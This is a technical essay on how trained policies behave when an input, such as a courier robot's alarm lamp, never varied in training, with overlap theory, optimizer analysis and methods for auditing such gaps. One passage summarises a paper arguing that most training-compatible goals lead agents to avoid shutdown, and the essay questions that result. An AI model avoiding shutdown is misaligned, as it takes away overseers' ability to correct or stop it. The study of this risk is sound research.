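# Policies that depend on inputs held constant during training: finding, bounding and reducing the dependence with the theory of overlap

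## What it means for an input never to vary in training

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to the actions it takes. Training adjusts this rule, usually a neural network, so that the agent earns more reward. Some of what the agent observes may stay the same throughout training. For example, a simulator may show the same weather in every run, or a company may put the same instructions at the top of every training conversation. A constant input is one that has a single value throughout training but may take other values in use. The policy will still act when that input changes, but training provides no evidence about how it should.

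In causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of treatments and other interventions, this gap is called a violation of overlap, or of positivity. Much of the theory on what one can still conclude despite such a violation also applies to trained policies.

A courier robot carries parcels around an office building. At each step it observes its position, the parcel's destination, the corridor ahead and the building's alarm lamp. It can go forward, turn left, turn right or stop, and it earns reward for each parcel it delivers. Engineers train it in a simulator over many thousands of episodes, each a complete delivery run. The simulator has no code for a fire, so the lamp is off in every episode, although nobody chose to keep it off. After training, the robot works in a real building, where one day the lamp comes on.

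### Why the training reward cannot separate two policies

The symbol x stands for everything the robot observes apart from the lamp, and ℓ stands for the lamp's state, 0 for off and 1 for on. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | x, ℓ) to each action a. The support of the training data is the set of input values, or combinations of values, that have positive probability in training. Here the support contains pairs (x, 0) but no pair (x, 1).

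The policy Deliver ignores the lamp. A second policy, Evacuate, acts exactly as Deliver does while the lamp is off and heads for the nearest exit when the lamp is on.

1. The simulator draws a starting observation before either policy has acted. Its distribution is the same for both, and the lamp is off.
2. With the lamp off, Deliver and Evacuate give the same probability to every action.
3. The simulator returns a reward and a next observation. These depend on the current state and the action, and the lamp stays off. So they too have the same distribution under both policies.
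4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends. Every complete episode therefore has the same probability under Deliver as under Evacuate.

The training objective is the expected total reward, J(π) = Σ P(episode | π) × R(episode), summed over all possible episodes. Both factors are the same for the two policies, so J(Deliver) = J(Evacuate). The probabilities π(a | x, 1) never enter the sum. More episodes would not change this, because the lamp would be off in those too.

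*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) gives a one-line version of the same fact for functions of binary inputs. Suppose each input is +1 or −1, and training holds input i at +1. If f fits the training data, then so does f(x) + (1 − xᵢ)Δ(x) for any function Δ, because 1 − xᵢ is zero on every training example. If the robot has ten other on/off inputs, there are 1,024 possible observations with the lamp on, and the robot can take any of four actions at each. Each way of behaving with the lamp off is therefore compatible with 4¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 10⁶¹⁶, deterministic policies.

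The slack extends to the goals one might infer from the robot's behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, divide an environment's states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. Shuffling the rewards of unvisited states turns one member of the set into another. The set includes both "deliver the parcel" and "deliver the parcel, unless the lamp is on, in which case get out of the way".

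### Overlap and identification

Causal inference starts from potential outcomes, which are the outcomes the same person or thing would have under each treatment it might receive. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, explains them with an invented prenatal programme that some hospitals adopt. Each hospital has one newborn death rate with the programme and another without it, and only one of these ever happens. The causal effect is the difference between the two, so estimating it requires filling in the rates that nobody observed.

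A quantity is identified when the distribution of the data, together with stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Identification concerns what one could learn from unlimited data of the same kind, so it does not depend on sample size.

Overlap is one of the assumptions that usually make identification possible. It requires that, within each context, every value we want to draw a conclusion about has a positive probability in the data. For a yes-or-no treatment A and background characteristics L, Labrecque writes it as 0 < Pr(A = 1 | L = l) < 1 for every observed l. Suppose that only tertiary hospitals, the specialised referral centres, took up the programme. Comparing hospitals of the same type gives an effect of zero in the tertiary hospitals and no estimate in the others. A regression that adjusts for hospital type would still give a single estimate of zero, and a careless reader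 would conclude that the programme has no effect in any hospital.

Like that regression, a neural network given a lit lamp returns action probabilities in the usual format, and nothing in the output shows that the training data included no lit lamps.

### The lamp as a treatment and the lamp as a population

There are two ways to translate the lamp into this language, and they suit different questions.

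In one, the lamp is a treatment that was never given: P(lamp on | context) = 0 in every context. The question is then what would have happened in a given episode if the lamp had been on. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2014) gives a small example of how prediction can fail here. In a robot version of it, L₁ is 1 if the corridor is busy and 0 if it is clear, each with probability one half, A is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, and the delay in minutes is L₁ + A. During data collection the lamp is never on. The prediction rule "the delay is L₁ if the lamp is off, and 0 if it is on" is therefore right with probability 1 on the data. If the lamp is then left on permanently, the true delay is 1 or 2 minutes, but the rule always predicts 0. The delay equals L₁ + A in both situations and there is no hidden common cause, so the error comes entirely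 from the missing overlap.

Analyzing the lamp as a treatment also requires defining "lamp on". Labrecque discusses this under consistency, the requirement that the treatment in the question match the treatment in the data. A technician who presses the test button lights the lamp in a quiet corridor, while a fire lights it when there is also smoke and people are running. These are different treatments, and the right response to them may well differ.

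In the other translation, the lamp's state is a characteristic of the episode, like a patient's age or gender, and the robot's actions are the treatments. Episodes with the lamp on are like a kind of patient that the study never enrolled. Finding the actions that work best in those episodes is then the problem studied in the literature on carrying trial results over to new populations.

Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, work through such a case. A randomised trial had compared two text messages, one offering a self-sampling kit for sexually transmitted infections and the other pointing to walk-in testing. The researchers kept only the 1,016 men in the trial and asked what the messages would do at a simulated clinic where 57% of patients were women. They need every combination of age and gender with positive probability at the clinic to have positive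 probability in the trial too. This holds for age but not for gender. Among the men, 53% of those offered a kit took a test within six weeks, against 21% of those pointed to walk-in testing. Although randomised, this comparison does not by itself identify the effect for women. Similarly, a robot that tries random actions in training with the lamp always off learns a lot about which actions work with the lamp off, but that does not by itself show which work with it on.

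The arithmetic carries over directly. If the lamp is on in a share p of episodes in use, and stays on or off for the whole episode, then

J_use(π) = (1 − p) × J_off(π) + p × J_on(π).

If lamp-off episodes in the building resemble those in the simulator, training measures J_off. The building's alarm records may give p. J_on remains unknown, though further assumptions can bound it.

One response is to make claims only about the population the study covered, but Zivich and colleagues point out that the clinic still has to offer its female patients something. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) shows that this restriction is sometimes unavoidable. If every variable that decides eligibility for the trial also matters for comparing the two populations, the conclusions can apply only to people who were eligible. Limiting claims about the robot to lamp-off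 episodes stays within the evidence, but it doesn't help the building manager on the afternoon of the fire.

### How this differs from the usual off-policy condition

The overlap condition that fails here is different from the one already used in reinforcement learning, though the two are easy to confuse. The existing condition comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of an older policy, the logging policy, to estimate how well a new policy would do. As *DOLCE* (2025) defines it, the condition fails when the new policy has a positive probability of taking an action in some context where the logging policy never takes it. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, treat this too as a failure of identification, and split the new policy's value into a part that can be identified from the data and a part that cannot. In practice, according to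 *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), existing methods cannot evaluate actions that the logging policy hardly explored.

All of this concerns actions in contexts that did occur. A logging policy that tries more actions does not add the missing contexts. Suppose the engineers have the robot choose among its four actions uniformly at random. Each action then has probability 1/4 at every observation, including observations with the lamp on, so the off-policy condition nominally holds everywhere, but there are still no records with the lamp on. The standard set-up assumes that contexts in use come from the same distribution as contexts in the records, and this assumption fails if the lamp is ever on in use.

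### What the robot should do, what training produces, what this robot does

"We don't know what the robot will do in a fire" can mean several things, and some of them are false.

It can mean that the training data do not determine what the robot should do with the lamp on, which the proof above establishes. The right answer is still available from outside the training data, since anyone in the building could say what a courier robot should do in a fire.

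When an input never varies in training, the result of training is also partly unpredictable. Abbe and colleagues write that "all bets are off for generalization" on inputs the learner never saw, but they add that each learning algorithm has its own bias there, which can be studied. Of all the functions that fit the training data, a given architecture and training method is more likely to produce some than others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, likewise expect that whether an agent learns the wrong goal depends mostly on such inductive biases.

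Krakovna and Kramar instead assume that training draws a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Under some further conditions, including that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it saw in training, they prove that most goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown in the new situation. The share of such goals is at least n/(n + 1), where n is the number of states the agent could reach and then keep revisiting for reward. The proof is sound given the uniform draw, but the result depends mostly on that assumption, and the biases that Abbe and colleagues find in the models they study are a reason to doubt the assumption.

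Finally, the sentence is false if it means that nobody can find out what this particular robot, with its parameters now fixed, does when the lamp is on. The policy is a program, so we can set ℓ = 1, run it and record the actions. This doesn't tell us whether the actions are good, and a test with a lit lamp and an empty corridor may miss what the robot does in smoke.

People sometimes conclude that a policy's response to an input value never seen in training is unknowable because the training objective does not depend on it, but an afternoon of testing would reveal the response. Others make the opposite mistake when they see a robot stop at a lit lamp and conclude that training taught it to stop. Training could not have taught it that if the lamp was never lit in training.

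### Inputs that vary only together

A constant input is the simplest case of missing variation. Variation is also missing when two inputs vary only together. Suppose the engineers add fires to the simulator, and in every fire the lamp comes on and a siren sounds. Each input now takes both of its values in training, so checking one input at a time reveals no problem, but "lamp without siren" and "siren without lamp" still have probability zero. Policies that evacuate for the lamp, for the siren, or only for both together all earn the same training reward.

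If two inputs are always equal in training, so that xᵢ = xⱼ, the free term carries the factor xᵢ − xⱼ instead of the 1 − xᵢ it had for a constant input. This factor is also zero on all the training data. Abbe and colleagues also treat looser restrictions, such as two voters who never both vote no, where only three of the four combinations occur. Medical trials have such gaps too. In an application in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025), the overlap condition fails for Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use.

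The two cases differ in how much information the data contain. With a constant lamp, the data contain nothing about fires. When the lamp and siren are tied together, the data show what to do when both are on, but not which of the two the policy should respond to. The best-known demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, where an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, involve inputs tied together in this way. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training.

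### Could not happen, or did not happen to

A cell in the data may be empty because the value could not have occurred, which is a structural violation, or because the value could have occurred but was rare or absent in the sample, which is a practical violation. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call these deterministic and stochastic, and tie the first to identification and the second to estimation. If people with characteristics z can never receive the treatment, the average outcome among treated people with characteristics z is undefined, whatever the sample size. If they can receive it but happened not to, a larger sample may help.

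We cannot tell from the data alone which of these has happened. In their example, one group in a table contains 15 people, all treated. The table could have come from a population where people in this group cannot go untreated. It could also have come from one where they go untreated 1% of the time, since a sample of 15 would then include no untreated people 86% of the time.

The robot's engineers can make the same calculation. If the simulator produces a fire in one episode out of 10,000, a training run of 5,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing none, and the log of a run without a fire looks just like a log from a simulator that has no fires. With 30,000 episodes the chance falls to 5%. If the code has no fires, the chance is 100% however long the run. To find out whether the simulator can produce a fire, the engineers need to read its code.

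Having the lamp on in a few training episodes does not fully solve the problem either. In *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that when a treatment is possible but very rare in some group, standard causal estimates give a few people very large weights and become unstable as a result. The training objective has a similar problem. If the lamp is on in a share α of training episodes, and total reward lies between 0 and R, then two policies that act the same when the lamp is off differ in expected reward by at most αR. With one fire in 10,000 episodes, that is 0.01% of the range. The objective can now differ between the two policies, but only slightly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) bases its analysis on this kind of case, where situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy are very rare in training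 and very common in use.

### When the agent can switch the lamp on itself

Step 3 of the proof relied on the lamp staying off whatever the robot does. This may fail if there is an alarm button on the corridor wall within reach of the robot's arm. Deliver and Evacuate still agree while the lamp is off, but if both sometimes press the button and turn the lamp on, they will then act differently and in general earn different totals. The training objective then depends on lamp-on behaviour. Training collects evidence about that behaviour only if the robot presses the button while exploring. Otherwise, the log will show the lamp always off, as before.

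Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero probability of meeting it during training. They illustrate this with a small cross-shaped world in which the agent must get to the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour. Along the best routes, colour predicts the correct move perfectly, so an agent that trains only on those routes could learn to steer by colour. If it also explores the other arms, it meets every colour in every position and the correlation disappears. The test, however, uses a white background. States with that background are unreachable in training, because the background is fixed before the agent's first move and its actions cannot change it.

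## What training leaves in the policy when an input is constant

Policies that differ only when the lamp is on earn the same training reward, so the reward doesn't determine which of them a training run produces. That depends partly on chance and partly on details that hardly anyone thinks of as decisions, such as the number used to encode "lamp off". In a small enough model, we can work out this dependence by hand.

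### One weight and one bias

Suppose the robot only chooses between going forward and stopping. It goes forward with probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where

z = w·x + v × c + b.

As before, x is everything the robot observes apart from the lamp. The number c encodes the lamp's state, w and v are weights, and b is the bias, which the network adds regardless of what the robot observes.

Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the objective. Both v and b affect the objective only through z. If g is the gradient with respect to z at some step, the gradient on b is g and the gradient on v is g × c.

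If the engineers code "off" as 0, the gradient on v is zero at every step, so training leaves v at its random starting value. If that value is 2, z jumps by 2 when the lamp comes on and c becomes 1.

Suppose the sensor outputs 1 for "off" and 0 for "on", as some alarm circuits do. Then v and b receive the same gradient at every step, so training adjusts their sum but never changes their difference, v − b. Suppose also that w·x = 0 in some corridor and training brings v + b to 4, so the robot goes forward with probability 0.98. If v started at 2 and b at 0, their difference is still 2, so v = 3 and b = 1. When the lamp comes on, c drops to 0 and the probability falls to σ(b) = σ(1) = 0.73.

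A smaller starting value would not have prevented this. If v and b had both started at 0, each would have ended at 2, and the lit lamp would lower the probability to 0.88. An input that is always 1 acts as a second bias, so gradient descent splits the fitted sum equally between its weight and the bias.

*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) proves a general law of this kind. If a continuous change to the parameters leaves the training loss the same, then, under a mild condition, training in very small steps conserves a corresponding quantity. Here, adding any amount to v and subtracting it from b leaves the loss the same, and the conserved quantity is v − b.

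### What weight decay removes

Weight decay is a training penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. In its plain form, it multiplies them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. If an input is always 0, only decay acts on v, so v shrinks to zero.

With "off" coded as 1, the outcome depends on whether the decay also applies to the bias. If it does, the difference v − b shrinks by the same factor at each step while the reward keeps the sum v + b near 4. A weak decay lowers the sum only slightly, so both parameters end close to 2. Some training code exempts biases from decay. In that case b stops changing only where g = 0, and there nothing opposes the decay of v, so v goes to 0 and b goes to 4.

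The table collects the results for runs that start from v = 2 and b = 0.

| Code for "off" | Weight decay | Final v | Final b | P(forward), lamp off | P(forward), lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0 | on v | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | none | 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 1 | on v and b | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1 | on v only | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

So weight decay on all parameters removes the dependence under one coding of the lamp and leaves half of the fitted sum on it under the other, although the two codings carry the same information. (Centring the input, which means subtracting its training average, would turn the second coding into the first.)

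The policy comes to depend more on a constant input when the constant is larger. If the input has the value c and the decay covers both parameters, they settle where v = c × b. For a thermometer that reads 20 °C throughout training, v ≈ 0.2 and b ≈ 0.01, so the robot's general tendency to go forward depends almost entirely on the thermometer.

Decay can also be too slow to matter. Kunin and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG-16 and found that the sum of certain weights in its last layer shrank along the exponential curve that their theory predicts. With the settings from one of their runs, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, a weight on an always-zero input would take about 69,000 steps to halve.

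### The first layer of a deep network

In a deep network, each unit j of the first layer has a weight vⱼ on the lamp and a bias bⱼ. The gradient on vⱼ is still c times the gradient on bⱼ, however many layers follow. So vⱼ keeps its starting value if c is always 0, and vⱼ − bⱼ keeps its starting value if c is always 1.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks whose training data are always zero in some of the d input directions. Only the first layer is trained. The weights on the constant directions keep their random initial values, so the trained network is sensitive to changes along them. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) If half of the directions are constant and half of the hidden units are active, the slope of the output in the constant directions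 is at least about 0.35, with a probability close to 1 when d is large. Under further conditions, a change much smaller than the input, along one fixed direction, can flip the network's answer on any input.

An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the training loss, multiplies the untouched weights by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ over T steps. Smaller random starting weights also help. In experiments by Melamed and colleagues, they made the network harder to fool with perturbations in directions absent from the data and had almost no effect in directions that were present.

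The result is mainly about many constant inputs acting together. By the same formulas, changing one constant input among 784 from 0 to 1, with half of the units active, typically moves the output by about 0.03. That would be harmless, but in most real networks the later layers also train, and they may amplify what the first layer passes on.

The argument also holds only if the lamp input has its own weights. If the robot sees the lamp through a camera and processes the image with a convolutional network, the network applies the same filters to the lamp's pixels as to the rest of the image, and training changes those filters. The response to a lit lamp then depends on what the filters learned from other bright red things, such as parcels.

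*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that as the training loss goes to zero, so does the slope of the model's output in any irrelevant input, provided that the input varies independently of the others over some interval. The bound on the slope is proportional to the loss divided by the square of the interval's width. For a constant input the width is zero, so the theorem gives no bound.

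A little variation may not be enough either. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) describes an "illusion of convergence". When the data vary only slightly in some directions, the loss becomes small while the weights on those directions are still far from their final values. A lamp that comes on in one episode out of 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001, so a flat training curve is poor evidence that the robot has finished learning about fires.

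### What Adam changes

Many large networks are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so all parameters move in steps of similar size. Adam still preserves both conserved quantities, because a gradient that is always zero produces no step and two parameters with identical gradients take identical steps.

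*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) showed that an L2 penalty on the weights is equivalent to weight decay under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but not under Adam. Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients are penalized less than they would be under weight decay. This led to AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates the difference and includes SGD with momentum among the methods where the two differ.

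For an input that is always 0, Adam's rescaling instead strengthens the penalty. The only gradient v receives comes from the penalty, and Adam scales it up to a step of ordinary size, however weak the penalty is. With a learning rate of 0.001 and Adam's usual settings, a weight of 2 halves in a little over 1,000 steps, compared with about 69,000 under AdamW with the same learning rate and λ = 0.01. For an input that is always 1, the choice between the two methods matters less, because v and b end up equal under either one if the penalty covers both.

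### Inputs that vary only together

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, treat tied inputs with linear algebra. Their example is a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations to pick up a coffee cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands next to the cup. Put each observation in a row of a matrix M, and suppose that the human's actions are U = M W*, where W* holds the human's true weights. If some columns of M always move together, there are non-zero matrices V with M V = 0. These make up the null space of M. Then

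M (W* + V) = M W* = U,

so infinitely many weight matrices reproduce the demonstrations exactly. Once somebody moves the bowl, the new observations no longer satisfy M V = 0, and the arm's actions differ from the human's. More demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place leave the null space as it was.

Constant inputs fit the same scheme. An input that is always 0 gives a column of zeros, so any weight on it is in the null space. An input that is always 1 duplicates the column of ones that multiplies the bias.

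Dai and colleagues note only that many solutions fit the data. In the linear model, we can also say which one gradient descent finds. Every update is a linear combination of rows of M, so the part of the weights in the null space of M keeps its starting value. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data.

In the example of the lamp and siren that always turn on together, let z now be the score for evacuating, and suppose that training brings it to −4 when both are off and +4 when both are on. If each alarm is coded 0 or 1, the bias is −4 and the two weights must add up to 8, with each alarm getting a weight of 4. When the lamp is on and the siren is off, z = 0 and the robot evacuates half the time.

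Suppose instead that the siren's input is a loudness of 3 when it sounds. Its gradient is then three times the lamp's, and the learned weights are 2.4 for the siren and 0.8 for the lamp. The robot now evacuates with probability 0.96 for the siren alone and 0.04 for the lamp alone, a difference caused by the choice of units. With Adam, both weights would be 2, and the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. Weight decay would not do much to strengthen the lamp's influence in either case, because keeping the total small requires both weights to some extent.

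### Far from the training data

Unlike a lamp, which has only one other state, a thermometer reading can move a long way from its training value. In the standard result on such cases, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary feedforward networks with ReLU units become almost exactly linear as soon as the input leaves the range of the training data. Straight lines fitted to the networks' outputs along directions leading away from the origin explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that very wide two-layer networks become linear in this way.

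Even for a linear function, extrapolation is reliable only if the training data cover every direction. In one test, the true function was linear, but one input was constant throughout training. The error outside the training data was much larger than when the data covered every direction.

The robot's weight of 0.2 per degree on its thermometer reading came from splitting a constant between two parameters, and doesn't reflect any effect of temperature. At 400 °C this weight gives z ≈ 80, so the robot goes forward into the fire with a probability that a computer would round to 1.

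*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) tested networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that their outputs diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens to zero on one side. It also found ensembles of networks that were confidently wrong far from the data. By contrast, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows, again in the theory of very wide networks, that a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size, keeps the output bounded at any distance from the training data. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, normally contain many such layers, so their outputs probably don't grow linearly without limit, though a bounded output can still favour the wrong action.

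Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisier pictures. The outputs drifted towards a single answer, which looks like the opposite of linear growth. That answer was close to the best one possible without using the input. For a classifier, the best such answer gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

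Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match less well with the directions the weights respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases determine the output. In the networks they examined, the biases alone came close to the best constant answer. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network, and they don't have a full account of when the pattern holds.

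The two findings are compatible, because Xu and colleagues scale inputs up along a direction, while Kang and colleagues study complex inputs that become less recognisable. Neither finding helps much in predicting the effect of a single lamp. If a policy did fall back on its best constant answer, the courier robot would mostly go forward, which is wrong in a fire. The policy might not even reach that constant answer. Where an always-1 input accounts for half of the fitted sum, as in the small model with v = b = 2, the bias alone is only half of the constant answer.

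### Simpler features and narrower choices

When two tied inputs could each support the right answer, networks often rely on the one that is easier to learn, a tendency called simplicity bias. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an account of how it arises. Once a network classifies an example correctly and confidently using one feature, that example adds almost nothing more to the gradient, so the other features get too little signal to develop. In the paper's demonstration, a slight shift of the data made two classes separable by a straight line, with a narrow margin. The network then used only the horizontal position, although it had also used the vertical position before the shift. Longer training, weight decay and a change to Adam did not restore the earlier curved boundary.

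More recent evidence is more favorable to Adam. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) study a small network trained on clusters of points where the best boundary is nonlinear. They prove that gradient descent learns a linear boundary from one feature, while a simplified Adam without momentum learns a nonlinear one from both. They also test four standard benchmarks with spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the right answer that may not hold in use. On these benchmarks, Adam gave better accuracy than SGD on the worst group, which is the combination of label and feature where the model does worst.

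The disagreement probably comes from the data rather than from Adam, since the two demonstrations use classes with different shapes. Either way, even if the courier robot relied on both the lamp and the siren, that would not determine what it does when they conflict.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct counts of which rule training produces. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had unequal numbers and was badly nested. A rule that checks for equal numbers and a rule that checks nesting therefore both fitted the training data perfectly. The test strings had equal numbers but bad nesting, such as "())(", so the two rules gave opposite answers.

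Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 followed a third rule on the test strings, accepting a string if its first bracket was an opening one. This rule would have failed on the training data, where these models were at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. All 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay learned to count.

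Weight decay also narrowed the spread of behaviour in the deeper models, but the rule it favoured depended on depth. It pushed two-layer models towards nesting and three-layer models back towards counting. An engineer who wanted the nesting rule would have found weight decay helpful with two layers and harmful with three, but could not have seen the difference in training accuracy. Chance also remained important, as some models that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data were more than 90 percentage points apart in accuracy on the test strings.

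## Finding the inputs and combinations that training left out

In the bracket experiment, no training string combined equal numbers of opening and closing brackets with bad nesting. Sorting the strings by those two properties could have revealed this gap before any training. This kind of audit takes few resources compared with a training run. Engineers list what the policy can observe, check whether each feature varied in training and which combinations of features appeared, and then compare the training inputs with the inputs they expect in use.

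### Counting values and combinations

The list should include inputs that people don't usually think of as information. For the courier robot, these might be the clock, the battery level and the colour of the wall behind the lamp. If the policy has a memory, the list should also include whatever it observed earlier in the episode.

Engineers can check a single feature by counting how often each of its values occurs in the training log. If the feature stays fixed within each episode, they should count episodes instead of time steps, since 1,000 time steps in an episode with the lamp off are only one observation of the lamp. A value that never occurs in n independent episodes may still have a probability of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so the engineers also need to read the simulator's code.

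Suppose the engineers have since added fires, alarm tests and smoking toasters to the simulator. They sort 10,000 episodes by lamp, smoke and time of day.

| Lamp | Day, no smoke | Day, smoke | Night, no smoke | Night, smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 6,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 50 |
| On | 300 | 400 | 150 | 0 |

Each feature takes both of its values, and every pair of values occurs. The lamp is on in smoke in 400 episodes and on at night in 150, and there is smoke at night in 50. But the lamp is never on in smoke at night. By day it comes on in 80% of smoky episodes. If smoke had the same causes at night, the probability of the lamp staying off in all 50 smoky night episodes would be about 10⁻³⁵, so chance would not be a plausible explanation. More likely, the simulated fires happen only in office hours and the smoke at night comes from toasters.

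A table of counts for every combination of features soon becomes useless as features are added. Twenty on/off features have 1,048,576 combinations, so 10,000 episodes leave at least 99% of them empty, and most of the empty ones don't matter. If one feature is continuous, like temperature, this happens with even fewer features, because a continuous variable has more possible values than there are data points (*A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues*, 2025).

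### Propensity scores and classifiers

The most common check for overlap in causal inference uses the propensity score, which is the probability that a case receives the treatment, given its other characteristics. Estimates close to 0 or 1 suggest that overlap fails. In the robot's table, the treatment is a lit lamp and the characteristics are smoke and time of day.

An estimated propensity score depends on the model used to fit it. A logistic regression with separate effects for smoke and night, fitted to the table, gives a 66% probability of a lit lamp on a smoky night, even though the log has no such cases. Adding a term for the combination of smoke and night would bring the estimate down to zero, but the engineers would have to think of adding it. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, object to propensity scores for this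 reason. They also note that extreme scores identify individual cases and may not show which subgroup has the gap.

A classifier can compare training with use in the same way. The engineers mix training inputs with an equal number of inputs recorded in the real building, and train the classifier to predict where each one came from. Its output, the probability that an input came from the building, is also a propensity score. For inputs that could not have occurred in training, the correct value is 1.

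The classifier's overall accuracy can mislead in both directions. If the lamp is on in 1% of the building's episodes and never in training, and nothing else differs, the best possible classifier is right 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance, even though overlap fails completely for the episodes with the lamp on. But real cameras produce noise that simulated ones may lack, and a classifier could reach nearly 100% on the noise alone. Accuracy is also high if training was much more varied than use, which does no harm. It is more useful to look at what the highest-scoring inputs have in common.

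### Trees that describe the gap

Decision trees do part of that work automatically. A tree splits the cases by one feature at a time, so each final group comes with a description such as "smoke, at night". *A discriminative approach for finding and characterizing positivity violations using decision trees* (Karavani, Bak and Shimoni, 2019) proposes PositiviTree, a method that trains an ordinary decision tree to predict the treatment. The suspected gaps are the final groups in which everyone or nearly everyone has the same treatment.

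As Chatton and colleagues describe it, the positivity regression trees (PoRT) algorithm builds a small tree for each feature alone, then for each pair, then for each trio, up to a chosen number of features γ. It reports any group that contains more than a share α of the sample and in which the treatment's frequency is below a threshold β. One common choice is β = 5/(√n × ln n), where n is the sample size.

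Chatton and colleagues tried this on survey data from 6,224 students, of whom 1,175 had been exposed to violence in childhood. With α = 1% and γ = 2, they found no gaps in exposure to violence, but they found 14 subgroups in which high religious involvement, a second variable in their analysis, was too rare. One subgroup consisted of 57 students who had been exposed to violence in childhood and whose parents' education levels both fell within certain below-average ranges. About 2% of them were highly religious, just under the threshold of 2.1%. The researchers judged that such a gap was due to chance, since people can be religious whatever their parents' education, but the algorithm cannot make that judgement.

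In the robot's table, trees with one feature find no gaps, because the lamp is on in at least 4.7% of the episodes in every group. The tree for smoke and time of day can isolate the 50 smoky nights, but with α = 1% PoRT would exclude them, because they make up only 0.5% of the log. This cut-off makes sense for estimating an average effect, because a small group hardly changes the average. For a robot that may encounter a fire, the small groups are the reason for the audit, so α should be far lower, even if that produces more false alarms. Once PoRT finds a gap using a feature, it also drops that feature from the larger trees, so it may miss other gaps that involve the feature.

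*Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues, 2024) presents BICauseTree, a method that checks for overlap as it estimates an effect. At each step it splits on the feature whose average differs most between treated and untreated cases, measured in units of the feature's spread. In the robot's table this difference is 0.88 for smoke and 0.26 for night, so the tree splits on smoke first. If its settings allow groups that small, it would then split the smoky episodes by time of day, which separates out the smoky nights. The method marks groups without overlap and gives no estimate for them.

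BICauseTree chooses one feature at a time to split on, so it can miss combinations of features that training left out. Suppose two fire doors are each open half the time, independently, and the lamp is on only when exactly one of them is open. Each door is then open equally often with the lamp on and with it off. BICauseTree finds no difference to split on and stops, although two of the four combinations of door positions never occur with the lamp on. Ordinary decision trees have the same weakness.

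### Why overlap fails when there are many features

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies strict overlap, a stronger condition that many estimation methods need. Strict overlap requires every propensity score to lie between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above zero, so no classifier can predict the treatment with an accuracy above 1 − η.

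With many features, small differences add up until a classifier can exceed any such limit. Suppose the treatment is again "came from the building", and an on/off feature is on in 50% of training episodes and 55% of the building's episodes. That feature alone hardly helps to tell the two groups apart. But with a thousand independent features like it, the best classifier is right about 94% of the time, so η can be at most 0.06.

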